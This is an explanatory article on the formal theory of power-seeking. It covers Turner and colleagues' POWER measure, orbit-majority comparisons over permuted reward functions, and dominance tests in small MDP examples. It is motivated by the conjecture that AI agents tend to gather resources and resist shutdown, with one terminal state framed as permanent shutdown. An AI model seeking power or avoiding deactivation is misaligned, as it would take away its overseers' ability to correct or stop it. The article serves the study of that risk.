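# Comparing the power of states by majority over permuted reward functions

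## States, rewards and average optimal value

Comparing states by majority over permuted reward functions is a way to judge whether one situation gives an agent more power than another when the agent's goal is unspecified. The method belongs to the theory of sequential decisions and grew out of a worry about artificial agents. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had conjectured that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist deactivation, since both help with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalise this conjecture. Their method takes a reward function (a number for each situation the agent can be in), forms every variant that reassigns the same numbers among the situations, and counts how many variants favour one situation over another.

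Situations are hard to compare because their value depends on the goal. A kitchen is useful to a baker and a soundproof room to a drummer, but nobody can say which is more useful without saying for whom. One can choose a probability distribution over goals and compare averages, but the result then depends on which goals the distribution favours. The alternative is a comparison that holds across many goals or many distributions, though some pairs of situations may then have no ranking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies the same problem with decision trees and concludes that, without real information about an agent's final goals, its options cannot always be ranked by power. Tarsney also says that ignorance of those goals should mean that a given set of utilities is equally likely to be assigned to the outcomes in any order.

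### An environment with eight states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action alone. The usual definition, as in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), includes a reward function. Turner and colleagues leave it out so that they can vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed. They define a reward function separately, as a vector r with one entry per state. A policy assigns one action to each state. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines the weight given to later rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t.

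Their running example has eight states, and each action has only one possible outcome. From the start state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or go to a terminal state ∅ and stay there forever. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the same example as a virtual environment in which ∅ is permanent shutdown. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state, and the agent can go from the entrance to either of the other two. In the right room, it can then stay where it is or move between the upper and lower states any number of times. The left room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state and must return to the lower one. The agent cannot leave a room after entering it.

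Suppose the upper left and lower left states have a reward of 1 and all other states have a reward of 0. An agent in the lower left state collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), while an agent in the lower right state collects nothing. If the reward is in the right room instead, the lower right state has the higher value. Yet the right room seems to let an agent do more regardless of where the reward is, and we need to explain in what sense.

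### Visit distributions and optimal value

The visit distribution of a policy from a given starting state is a vector with one entry per state. The state the agent is in now adds 1 to its entry, the next state adds γ, the one after that adds γ², and so on, weighted by probability if the outcomes are uncertain. The entries sum to 1/(1−γ) for every policy. From ∅ there is only one visit distribution, with 1/(1−γ) on ∅ and zeros elsewhere. From the lower left state there are two. If the agent stays, the lower left entry is 1/(1−γ) and the rest are zero. If it alternates between the lower left and upper left, their entries are 1/(1−γ²) and γ/(1−γ²) respectively. From the lower right state there are three, because the agent can also move to the upper right and stay there.

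Reinforcement learning has a name for these tallies, the successor representation, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) puts its appeal neatly: value splits into a product of the dynamics and the goals. In symbols, a policy with visit distribution f has value f·r, each tally times the reward of its state, added up. The optimal value of a state s is the largest such product available from it:

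V(s, γ) = max f·r, over all visit distributions f that start from s.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and the reward is 0.4 in the lower left state and 1 in the upper left. Staying in the lower left is worth 0.8 and alternating between the two is worth 1.2, so the optimal value of the lower left state is 1.2. Other rewards could make a different option optimal, but the list of options depends only on the environment. The optimal value is the maximum over that list, so a state with more options has more ways to reach a high value.

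### From average optimal value to POWER

The average optimal value of a state is the mean of its optimal values over reward functions drawn from a distribution D. We optimize for each reward function before averaging because the agent knows its goal by the time it acts, and only the observer is uncertain about it. If we averaged the rewards first and then looked for the best policy, any distribution that gives all states the same mean reward would make every policy tie and all states equally valuable.

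Turner and colleagues interpret the average in practical terms. Suppose an agent receives tasks from D at intervals, with enough time between them to reach any state. To do well over the long run, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value, since it doesn't know what the next task will be.

As a measure of power this quantity has two defects. It includes the reward of the starting state, which the agent receives whatever it does, so that a state could score well merely by being rewarding to stand in. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the tallies sum to 1/(1−γ). Turner and colleagues correct both, and write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday notion:

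POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over D of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of the starting state. The subtraction removes only the initial visit; if the agent stays put or comes back, the later visits still count. What remains of the tally sums to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1−γ), and the factor in front is exactly the inverse. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as a single reward. (At γ = 0 and γ = 1 it is the limit of the formula.) It also follows that two states from which the agent has the same choice of next steps have the same POWER under every distribution.

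Turner and colleagues call this power because they follow what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is a capacity to bring things about, whether or not its holder uses it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses money as the standard example, since it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint as the opposite case. The definition does not mention power over other people.

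Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure, is how much the agent's actions can influence the state n steps later. In a deterministic world that the agent fully observes, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to pick n, and that the measure misses how present choices limit later ones. The eight-state example supports their objection. After any number of steps, the agent can reach two states from the lower left and two from the lower right, so both positions score one bit, even though the agent can settle in whichever state it prefers only in the right room.

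Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make a related complaint, that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their own measure is meant for AI systems that should preserve human power. It takes a person's discounted probability of attaining each of a set of possible goals, raises each probability to an exponent above 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty therefore has log₂ k bits of power. The set of goals is still an input, and the only requirement on it is that every state of the world belong to at least one goal.

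POWER also assumes an ideal agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues concede that this can sound wrong, because some policy has the reader picking the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say that the reader has the power to win. They give the example of an environment with an astronomical number of actions and five possible final states, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action. With γ = 1 and uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the starting state has POWER 5/6. If the best policy is replaced with the best one the agent knows, the value is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random and 3/4 for one that has found the three easily reached final states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later dropped the assumption that agents act optimally, but still measured the power of a state by its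 average optimal value over a wide range of reward functions.

### POWER under uniform rewards, and a reversal

In the eight-state example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that starts in ∅ can only stay there, so it collects the reward of ∅ at every step. The mean of that reward is 1/2, so the POWER of ∅ is 1/2.

In the lower right state, write x for the reward there and y for the reward in the upper right. After the two corrections, staying is worth x and crossing over for good is worth y. Alternating is worth a mixture of the two and so never beats the better of them. The agent gets the larger of two independent draws, which averages 2/3. (For n draws the average is n/(n+1), a rule that *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal companion to the paper, uses throughout.)

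The lower left state takes one more step. Let x now be its own reward and y that of the upper left. Staying is again worth x, but the agent cannot settle in the upper left, and the best it can do with a high y is to alternate, which is worth (y + γx)/(1+γ). Half the time x is the larger draw; the agent stays and gets 2/3 on average. In the other half it alternates. The larger draw then averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, which gives (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ). The mean of the two cases is

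POWER(lower left, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

At γ = 0.5 this is 11/18, or about 0.61. As γ approaches 0, it rises towards 2/3, the figure for the right room, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by being unable to stay in the upper left. As γ approaches 1, it falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58. The upper left state, where the agent has no choice for one step, has a POWER of (1−γ)/2 plus γ times the POWER of the lower left state.

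| State | Possible next states | POWER, independent uniform rewards | POWER, reward of 1 on ∅ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Upper left | lower left | (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1+γ) | 0 |
| Lower left, left entrance | lower left, upper left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0 |
| All three right-room states | lower right, upper right | 2/3 | 0 |

The uniform column fits the intuition that more options mean more power, and part of the pattern holds for other distributions too. Turner and colleagues prove that when all states draw their rewards independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution, every state's POWER is at least the mean reward, and equals it only if the state has a single visit distribution. So ∅ has the minimum POWER under every such distribution.

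The last column gives POWER for a distribution outside that class, in which ∅ has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0 with certainty. An agent in ∅ collects 1 forever, so ∅ has POWER 1, the maximum on this scale. The start state also has POWER 1, since shutdown is one step away, while every state in the two rooms has POWER 0. The environment and the formula are unchanged, but the state with the fewest options now has more POWER than either room. A less extreme distribution can also produce this reversal. If the reward of ∅ is uniform between 0.5 and 1 and all other rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, ∅ has POWER 3/4 and the right room has 2/3.

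Turner and colleagues at first excluded such cases by assuming that every state draws its reward independently from one common distribution. The informal companion defends this assumption as a way to exclude silly situations in which only one state ever carries reward, but concedes that realistic tasks do not fit it. According to a note added to the companion in July 2021, the theorems no longer need the assumption. Turner and colleagues instead start from any bounded distribution and count over its relabellings, which are all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. The distribution that rewards only ∅ is then one of eight variants, one for each state that could receive the single reward.

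## What "most" means: counting within every orbit

In one of those eight variants, the one with the reward on ∅, ∅ has more POWER than the lower right state. In two it has less, because an agent in the lower right state can collect the reward forever if the reward is there or in the upper right. In the other five, neither state leads to the reward, so both have POWER 0. The count therefore favours the lower right state by two to one, with five ties. Turner and colleagues build their comparison from counts like this one, and they require the count to favour the same state whatever the starting distribution. Thorstad, who calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model, puts "most" in quotation marks when summarising it, which is fair because the word has a technical meaning here that few readers would guess.

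### From permutations to orbits

A permutation φ maps each state to a state, with no two states mapped to the same one. Five states have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations and eight states have 40,320, including the identity, which leaves every state where it is. Applying φ to a reward function moves the reward at each state s to state φ(s). If the reward function is written as a vector, this is multiplication by a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

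A permutation φ moves rewards between states without changing the environment. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 on the upper left and lower left states, the lower left state has POWER 1 and the lower right state has POWER 0. If φ swaps lower left with lower right and upper left with upper right, the rewards end up in the right room, so the lower left state now has POWER 0 and the lower right state has POWER 1. This φ happens to match one room with the other, but a permutation need not respect the layout. Another permutation could put a reward on the start state, to which the agent can never return.

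Distributions over reward functions permute in the same way. If a reward function is drawn from D and then permuted by φ, the distribution of the result is called the pushforward of D, written φ·D. Suppose D is the earlier distribution that favours ∅, drawing its reward between 0.5 and 1 and the other states' rewards between 0 and 1. If φ swaps ∅ with the lower right state, then φ·D draws the lower right state's reward between 0.5 and 1 and ∅'s reward between 0 and 1. Any dependence between rewards is permuted too. If D always gives two states equal rewards, φ·D always gives equal rewards to the two states φ sends them to.

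The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that permutations can make from it. Because it is a set, a distribution that several permutations produce appears in it only once, and orbits therefore differ greatly in size:

- A reward function with eight different values on eight states has an orbit of 40,320.
- The distribution that favours ∅ has an orbit of eight, one for each state that could have the better draw.
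- In an illustration by Turner and colleagues, a bell-shaped distribution over the rewards of two states has an orbit of two: itself and its mirror image with the axes exchanged.
- A distribution that draws every state's reward independently from one common source has an orbit of one, since permuting it changes nothing.

Distributions of the last kind are called exchangeable, and they do not require independent draws. For example, assigning a fixed list of numbers to the states in random order gives an exchangeable distribution.

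Every distribution belongs to exactly one orbit, because any permutation can be undone by another. Permuting a reward function moves its rewards between states without changing their values, so a reward function with values 0 and 1 is in a different orbit from one with values 0 and 2, even if they reward similar behaviour. Comparing the members of one orbit therefore shows how the verdict depends on which states get which rewards.

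### The inequality

Fix two states A and B, a discount rate γ, and a class of distributions. Write POWER(A | D′) for the POWER of A when the rewards come from the distribution D′. Turner and colleagues write POWER(A) ≥most POWER(B) when the following holds for every distribution D in the class:

number of D′ in the orbit of D with POWER(A | D′) > POWER(B | D′)
≥ number of D′ in the orbit of D with POWER(A | D′) < POWER(B | D′).

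Their definition is more general. Any two numbers that depend on the distribution can replace the two POWERs, for example the probabilities that each of two actions is optimal.

The formula compares counts within each orbit and requires the comparison to hold for every orbit. Within one orbit, B may have strictly more POWER than A for many members, as long as A has strictly more for at least as many. If B has the larger count in even one orbit, the whole statement is false. Turner and colleagues suggest imagining the members of an orbit as voters who decide which state has strictly more POWER. The relation then means that A wins or ties the vote in every orbit.

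However, A can draw with B in an orbit. If every orbit were a draw, the relation would hold in both directions. To show that A has the advantage, one must also show that the relation from B to A fails, which requires at least one orbit that A wins outright. Turner and colleagues state this as a separate part of their results.

For POWER, the class consists of all distributions whose rewards stay within some finite bounds. This condition guarantees that the averages exist and excludes very little. Every individual reward function on finitely many states satisfies it, as does every distribution mentioned so far except the bell-shaped one.

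### Three outcomes, counted in full

An environment with five states can be checked by hand. State s1 has one action, which leads to the terminal state x. State s2 has two actions, which lead to the terminal states y and z. An agent that leaves s1 stays in x forever, so the POWER of s1 is the mean reward of x. The POWER of s2 is the mean of the larger of the rewards of y and z. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

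With a single reward function that has five different values, say 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, there is nothing to average, and s2 has more POWER than s1 whenever y or z has a higher reward than x. The orbit has 120 members. Each of x, y and z has the highest reward of the three equally often, so s1 has more POWER for 40 members and s2 for 80, with no ties.

Turner and Tadepalli give a smaller version of this count, based on the video game Pac-Man. The player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, four make one of the fruits the best outcome and two make death the best. The five-state example also assigns rewards to two other states, so each ranking of x, y and z occurs 20 times and the 4-to-2 split becomes 80 to 40.

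The count changes when some of the rewards are equal. Put a reward of 1 on one state and 0 on the other four. The orbit now has five members, one for each position of the 1. If the 1 is on y or z, s2 has more POWER. If it is on x, s1 has more. If it is on s1 or s2, it doesn't affect either state's POWER, and they tie at 0. So two members strictly favour s2, one strictly favours s1, and two are ties. Two in five is not "most" in the ordinary sense, but the inequality holds because 2 is at least 1.

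If instead one state has reward 0 and the other four have reward 1, s2 always gets 1, because at least one of y and z has reward 1. The state s1 gets less than 1 only when the 0 is on x. So one member of the orbit favours s2, none favours s1, and four tie.

The table gives these results together with other orbits in the same environment, all calculated directly.

| Starting reward function or distribution | Orbit members | Favour s2 | Favour s1 | Tie |
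|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five different rewards | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| One 1, four 0s | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two 1s, three 0s | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Three 1s, two 0s | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Four 1s, one 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The same reward everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One state uniform on 0.5 to 1, the rest uniform on 0 to 1, all independent | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All uniform on 0 to 1, independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

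In the second-to-last row, s1 has POWER 3/4 and s2 has 2/3 when x has the better draw. When y or z has it, s1 drops to 1/2 and s2 rises to 19/24, which is the expected maximum of one better draw and one ordinary draw. When s1 or s2 has it, s1 has 1/2 and s2 has 2/3.

A short argument proves the claim for every orbit, not just for the eight rows in the table. Suppose that s1 has more POWER than s2 under some distribution D, so that the mean reward of x exceeds the mean of the larger of y and z. Swap the rewards of x and y. The POWER of s1 is now the old mean of y, which is at most the old POWER of s2. The POWER of s2 is now the mean of the larger of the old x and z, which is at least the old mean of x. So s2 has more POWER after the swap. The swap therefore pairs each member of an orbit that favours s1 with a member that favours s2, and no two share a partner, because repeating the swap restores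 the original distribution. So in every orbit, at least as many members favour s2 as favour s1. The reverse relation fails, as the first row of the table shows.

### Ties and "at least half"

The relation implies that at least half of every orbit gives s2 at least as much POWER as s1, which Turner and colleagues prove as a lemma. It does not imply that at least half of every orbit gives s2 strictly more POWER, since only 40% of the orbit with a single 1 does. The lemma holds because, by the definition of the relation, at least half of the members that are not tied favour s2. Every tied member also gives s2 at least as much POWER as s1, so including the ties cannot lower the share.

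The converse of the lemma is false. With a single 1, s2 has at least as much POWER as s1 for four of the five members, but s1 has at least as much as s2 for three of them, since the two ties count for both states. Both states therefore satisfy "at least half, allowing for ties", so that condition cannot show which has the advantage. The definition avoids this by excluding ties from the comparison.

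The number of ties depends partly on how one measures power. If the comparison used average optimal value, which includes the starting state's reward, a 1 on s1 would count for s1 and a 1 on s2 would count for s2. The score for reward functions with a single 1 would then be 3 to 2, with no ties.

If an orbit has just one member, "at least half" of it means that member, so the relation reduces to an ordinary inequality, as Turner and colleagues note in a second lemma. If POWER(A) ≥most POWER(B), then A has at least as much POWER as B under every bounded exchangeable distribution. The last row of the table is an example, with POWER of 2/3 for s2 and 1/2 for s1.

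### Members, permutations and weights

Counting permutations instead of orbit members gives the same ratio. Five states have 120 permutations, while the orbit with a single 1 has only five members. There are 24 permutations that put the 1 on y, because they must send the rewarded state to y but can arrange the other four states in any order. The same holds for each of the other places, so the counts are 48 for s2, 24 for s1 and 48 ties, instead of 2, 1 and 2. In general, the number of permutations that lead to a given member equals the number that leave the starting distribution unchanged, so every member of an orbit is counted equally often.

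The definition counts only within each orbit and does not count or average across orbits, so it avoids having to choose a measure over all reward functions. Rewards can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many reward functions, and no probability distribution spreads evenly over all of them. The share that favours s2 could therefore depend on the measure chosen. An orbit is finite, so plain counting is enough, and the claim has to hold in each orbit separately. If a probability distribution over reward functions is exchangeable, a reward function drawn from it is at least as likely to favour s2 as to favour s1, because this is true within every orbit. With independent uniform rewards, the five values are all different with probability 1, and the chances are 2/3 for s2 and 1/3 for s1.

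Every member of an orbit has the same weight. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that the voting picture and the word "most" both imply this, but that designers may in fact be more likely to specify some members than others.

Definitions also differ on which members count. In the 2021 definition, the class of distributions determines which orbits to examine, and every member of those orbits counts, even those outside the class. Turner and Tadepalli count only the members inside the class, as does *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which builds on their paper. For the class of all bounded distributions this makes no difference, since permuting a bounded distribution gives another bounded one. For a narrower class the result can flip. Suppose the class contains only two reward functions, one with a single 1 on x and one with a single 1 on s1. Under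 the 2021 definition, the orbit still has five members and s2 wins by 2 to 1. Under the later definition, only the two members in the class count. One favours s1 and the other is a tie, so s1 wins by 1 to 0.

### Winners and margins

The count depends only on which state has more POWER under each member of the orbit, not on how much more. For example, the lower right and lower left states of the eight-state environment can be compared over the eight variants that place a single reward of 1 on one state. If the reward is on the lower right or upper right state, the lower right state has POWER 1 and the lower left state has 0. If it is on the lower left state, these values are swapped. If it is on the upper left state, where the agent cannot stay, the lower left state has only 1/(1+γ), or 2/3 at γ = 0.5, and the lower right state has 0. The two states tie in the other four variants.

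Each state has the higher POWER in two of the eight variants, so this orbit is a tie. The lower right state has the higher average across the eight because it wins one variant by a larger margin, but the size of a margin doesn't affect the count. The lower right state does have the advantage in other orbits, such as the one-member orbit of independent uniform rewards, where its POWER is higher whenever γ is above 0.

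Within a single member, however, margins do matter, because POWER is an average. In the five-state environment, consider a distribution that gives y a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and x a reward of 10 with probability 0.1, with every other state getting 0 in each case. The POWER of s1 is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and that of s2 is 0.9. This distribution counts as one member in favour of s1, although nine out of ten reward functions drawn from it favour s2. Its orbit has 20 members, of which 12 favour s2, 6 favour s1 and 2 are ties. A majority of the distributions in an orbit is therefore different from a majority of the reward functions drawn from any one of them.

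### Statements about a single reward function

A distribution over reward functions amounts to a single goal when it gives one reward function R with certainty. Turner and colleagues call such a distribution degenerate. The POWER of a state then depends on R alone, because there are no other reward functions to average over. Permuting the distribution produces one that gives the permuted function φ·R with certainty, so the distribution's orbit matches the orbit of R, as in the first six rows of the table.

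Since these distributions are bounded, the relation covers all of them. So for any reward function on the five states, at least as many distinct rearrangements of its values give s2 the higher POWER as give it to s1. This statement involves no probabilities and no uncertainty about the agent's reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when one knows exactly which reward function the agent will optimise.

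The count does not determine which state has more POWER for a particular reward function, even when that function is known. If the designer has put the highest reward on x, then s1 has more POWER than s2 for that agent. This is consistent with the relation, which implies that at least one other member of the orbit favours s2.

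## Majority compared with agreement of every reward function

The orbit majority allows exceptions, such as reward functions that give x the highest reward in the three-outcome environment. A stricter relation rules them out. Say that state s unanimously dominates state s′, at a given discount rate, if s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every reward function. POWER under a distribution is an average of POWER under single reward functions, so s also has at least as much POWER as s′ under every bounded distribution. An observer could rely on such a ranking without assuming anything about the agent's goal, but few pairs of states satisfy it.

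### A test for unanimous dominance

Take a visit distribution f from s, remove the visit at the start, and rescale:

g = (1−γ)/γ × (f − e_s),

where e_s has a 1 in the entry for s and zeros elsewhere, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. The entries of g are never negative and add up to 1. They give the share of the agent's discounted future that it spends in each state, so call g a future visit distribution. Under a single reward function r, the POWER of s is the largest value of g·r over the future visit distributions from s.

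The test also needs the convex hull of a set of points, which consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. The test is then:

s unanimously dominates s′ exactly when every future visit distribution from s′ lies in the convex hull of those from s.

This is a direct derivation from the definition of POWER, not a theorem quoted from the literature, although the geometry behind it is standard.

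If every future visit distribution from s′ is a weighted average of future visit distributions from s, then the POWER of s′ is at most the POWER of s for every reward function r. This is because, for each distribution g′ from s′, g′·r is the same weighted average of the products of r with the distributions from s. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so g′·r is at most the POWER of s for every g′.

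For the other half, suppose some g′ from s′ lies outside the hull. The hull of finitely many points is closed and convex. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) proves that a flat boundary can separate such a set from any point outside it, with a gap. So some vector p makes p·g′ larger than p·g for every g in the hull. Since p has one entry per state, it is a reward function, and under it s′ has more POWER than s. We can shift and rescale p so that its entries lie between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the POWER of both states, and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales both, so neither step changes which state has more.

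*Support Functions* (Border, 2019) states the same fact in a form closer to the test. A point x belongs to the closed convex hull of a set exactly when, for every vector p, p·x is at most the supremum of p·a over points a in the set. So two states have equal POWER under every reward function exactly when their hulls are the same.

The hull also has a meaning in terms of behaviour. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove that the discounted visit counts of all policies, including randomised ones, form the convex hull of the counts of the deterministic policies. They count visits to state-action pairs, but summing over actions gives the result for states. So s dominates s′ if, for every policy from s′, some policy from s, possibly a randomised one, has the same discounted visit counts.

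The lower left and upper left states of the eight-state environment show why the test needs the hull. At γ = 0.5, an agent in the upper left must first go down. It then spends either none or 1/3 of its discounted future in the upper left, depending on whether it stays below or alternates. From the lower left, the shares are 0 and 2/3. Neither equals 1/3, but an even mixture of staying and alternating does. The lower left state therefore dominates the upper left. The reverse fails because no mixture of 0 and 1/3 gives 2/3.

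If one reward function violates dominance, so do all those close enough to it. If p favours s′ by a margin of δ, every reward function that differs from p by less than δ/2 in each entry also favours s′. In the three-outcome environment, a reward of 1 on x alone favours s1 by 1, so any reward function with more than 1/2 on x and less than 1/2 on y and z also favours s1. If the three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they meet this condition with probability 1/8 and favour s1 with probability 1/3.

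### Where every reward function agrees

Ordinary optimal value includes the reward of the starting state. When γ is below 1, no state s has an optimal value at least as high as that of a different state s′ under every reward function. If the reward is 1 at s′ and 0 everywhere else, the optimal value W of s′ is at least 1. An agent starting from s reaches s′ at least one step later, if at all, so the optimal value of s is at most γW, which is less than W. Exchanging the two states gives a reward function under which s has the higher value.

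POWER leaves out the reward from the first visit to a state, so all reward functions can agree on some comparisons. For example, at γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 on ∅ alone, the start state has an optimal value of 9 and ∅ has one of 10, but both have POWER 1. The start state dominates ∅ at every discount rate, because the agent can enter ∅ at the next step and then have the same future as if it had started there.

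More generally, s dominates s′ if every next step available from s′ is also available from s, with the same probabilities. The simplest case is the upper and lower inner states of the right room. From each, the agent can go to either of them next, so they have equal POWER under every reward function. Their lists of future visit distributions differ slightly, because alternating from the lower right means visiting the upper right first, which gives it the larger share. But the lists have the same hull, the segment from "always lower right" to "always upper right".

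Tarsney uses the same idea for decision trees. In Tarsney's first definition, one position has at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other offers. The examples include survival, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same one by doing nothing, and free information, which an agent can always ignore. Tarsney calls the survival argument somewhat idealised. It depends on the surviving agent still having access to the destroyed agent's lottery, and the corresponding condition holds for only some states in the eight-state environment. The start state dominates ∅ because shutdown is still available there. An agent in either room can no longer reach ∅, so a reward on ∅ alone gives ∅ more POWER than any room state.

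Tarsney expects that inclusion will "rarely if ever" rank the options of a real agent, because most choices close off something that another choice leaves open. One example is a square board that Karwowski and colleagues use in some of their experiments, where the agent can wait or move one square up, down, left or right, and two opposite corners are terminal. On a 10 by 10 board, with any γ strictly between 0 and 1, an agent on a non-terminal square s′ can wait there, or step to any neighbouring square and remain there. Each of these futures puts the whole share on one square. A weighted average can do that only if one of the distributions being averaged already does, so if a square s dominates s′, the agent must be able to reach each of those squares from s in a single step.

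A square s dominates a non-terminal square s′ only if s is next to s′ and to every other neighbour of s′. This is impossible because, if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, all the neighbours of s′ have the same colour, and squares of the same colour are never adjacent. Terminal corners are easier to match because the agent can only stay there, and the two squares beside each corner dominate it. By this calculation, dominance holds in only 4 of the board's 4,950 pairs.

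At γ = 1, by contrast, POWER depends only on the recurrent state distributions (RSDs) available to the agent, which are the long-run shares of time that it can spend in each state. Delays in reaching those states don't affect it. Every non-terminal square dominates every other square, so dominance holds in at least one direction for 4,949 pairs, all except the pair of terminal corners. However, 4,753 of these are ties between non-terminal squares, which can all reach one another.

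Some states still have nearly equal POWER when γ is just below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move with certainty from each of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWERs of the two states differ by at most (c−b)(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWERs of neighbouring non-terminal squares differ by at most 0.01, whatever the goal.

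In the eight-state environment, the start state leads to every long-run cycle, so at γ = 1 it dominates all seven other states. The table gives the results for all 28 pairs, calculated directly.

| Pair | Number of pairs | γ strictly between 0 and 1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right-room states | 3 | Always equal | Always equal |
| Left entrance and lower left | 1 | Always equal | Always equal |
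| Upper left and another left-room state | 2 | The other state dominates | Always equal |
| Start and ∅ | 1 | Start dominates | Start dominates |
| Start and a room state | 6 | No dominance | Start dominates |
| A room state and ∅ | 6 | No dominance | No dominance |
| A right-room and a left-room state | 9 | No dominance | No dominance |

### Nested options and similar options

The orbit majority ranks the 15 pairs in the last two rows. It favours the room states over ∅ and the right room over the left, and the reverse relation does not also hold for any of these pairs when γ is above 0. The options in these pairs are separate but similar. An agent in the lower right can stay there forever, just as an agent in ∅ must stay in ∅, and swapping the rewards of the two states turns one future into the other. The swap pairs each reward function that favours ∅ with one that favours the lower right,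 but those that favour ∅ still exist, so the reward functions do not all agree. Likewise, swapping each left-room state with its right-room counterpart turns every future in the left room into one in the right room. The three-outcome environment has the same structure, so a reward on x alone is enough to prevent unanimity there but does not change the majority.

Options are nested when s offers all the futures that s′ offers, and perhaps more. No relabelling is then needed, so the permutation can be the identity, which leaves every state where it is. Turner and colleagues use the identity this way in a proof comparing two states at γ = 1. The first state gives access to every long-run pattern that could be uniquely best from the second, and to others. With independent uniform rewards, their POWERs are 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues conclude that the first state has at least as much POWER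 for most distributions. Because the permutation is the identity, the proof also supports the stronger conclusion that no reward function gives the second state more POWER.

The general condition for an orbit majority, that s "contains a copy" of s′, requires an involution that turns each visit distribution from s′ that could be uniquely best into one from s. (An involution is a permutation that undoes itself, so it consists of swaps.) The visit distributions include the first visit, so the involution must swap s with s′ if they are different states. As a result, the condition can fail even when s dominates s′ under every reward function. For example, the lower left state dominates the upper left in this way but doesn't contain a copy of it, because both visit distributions from the upper left involve two states, while only one from the lower left does.

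Whether an extra option makes a set more likely to be chosen also depends on whether the sets are nested or only similar. Tarsney considers agents whose utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of utility functions, and almost never makes an agent indifferent between all outcomes. If one set of lotteries strictly includes another, such an agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set. The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem to find utility functions for which an added lottery is strictly better. If the larger set includes only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent may be no more likely to choose it.

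In Tarsney's example, agents split evenly between two options, even though the second seems to offer everything the first does and more. The first option gives outcomes o1, o2 and o3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second leads to a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 lottery is the first option with the probabilities of o1 and o2 swapped, and the other lottery is an addition. The addition helps only agents who prefer o2 to o1, and they would have chosen the second option without it. Agents who prefer o1 to o2 still choose the first option.

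If we turn the two options into states of an MDP with three terminal outcomes, POWER gives a different answer. Every orbit of single reward functions is still evenly split, with exactly half of the reward functions that give o1 and o2 different rewards favouring the second state. But an agent that prefers o2 now gains twice as much from having the second state as an agent that prefers o1 loses. Under independent uniform rewards, the first state has POWER 1/2 and the second has 19/36. The second state therefore has an orbit majority that does not hold in reverse, and this advantage comes entirely from distributions that average over reward functions.

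### From unanimity to majority to average

Unanimous dominance and the orbit majority are the first two of three relations, each of which implies the next:

1. A has at least as much POWER as B under every reward function.
2. POWER(A) ≥most POWER(B) over all bounded distributions.
3. A has at least as much POWER as B under every bounded exchangeable distribution.

Unanimity implies the majority. If A has at least as much POWER as B under every reward function, the same is true on average, so no distribution in any orbit favours B. The count for B is therefore 0 in every orbit, and the count for A is at least as high. If some reward function gives A strictly more POWER, the count for A is higher than the count for B in that function's orbit.

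The second implication is Turner and colleagues' lemma on one-member orbits. An exchangeable distribution is the only member of its orbit, so if it gave B more POWER than A, B would have a majority of 1 to 0 in that orbit.

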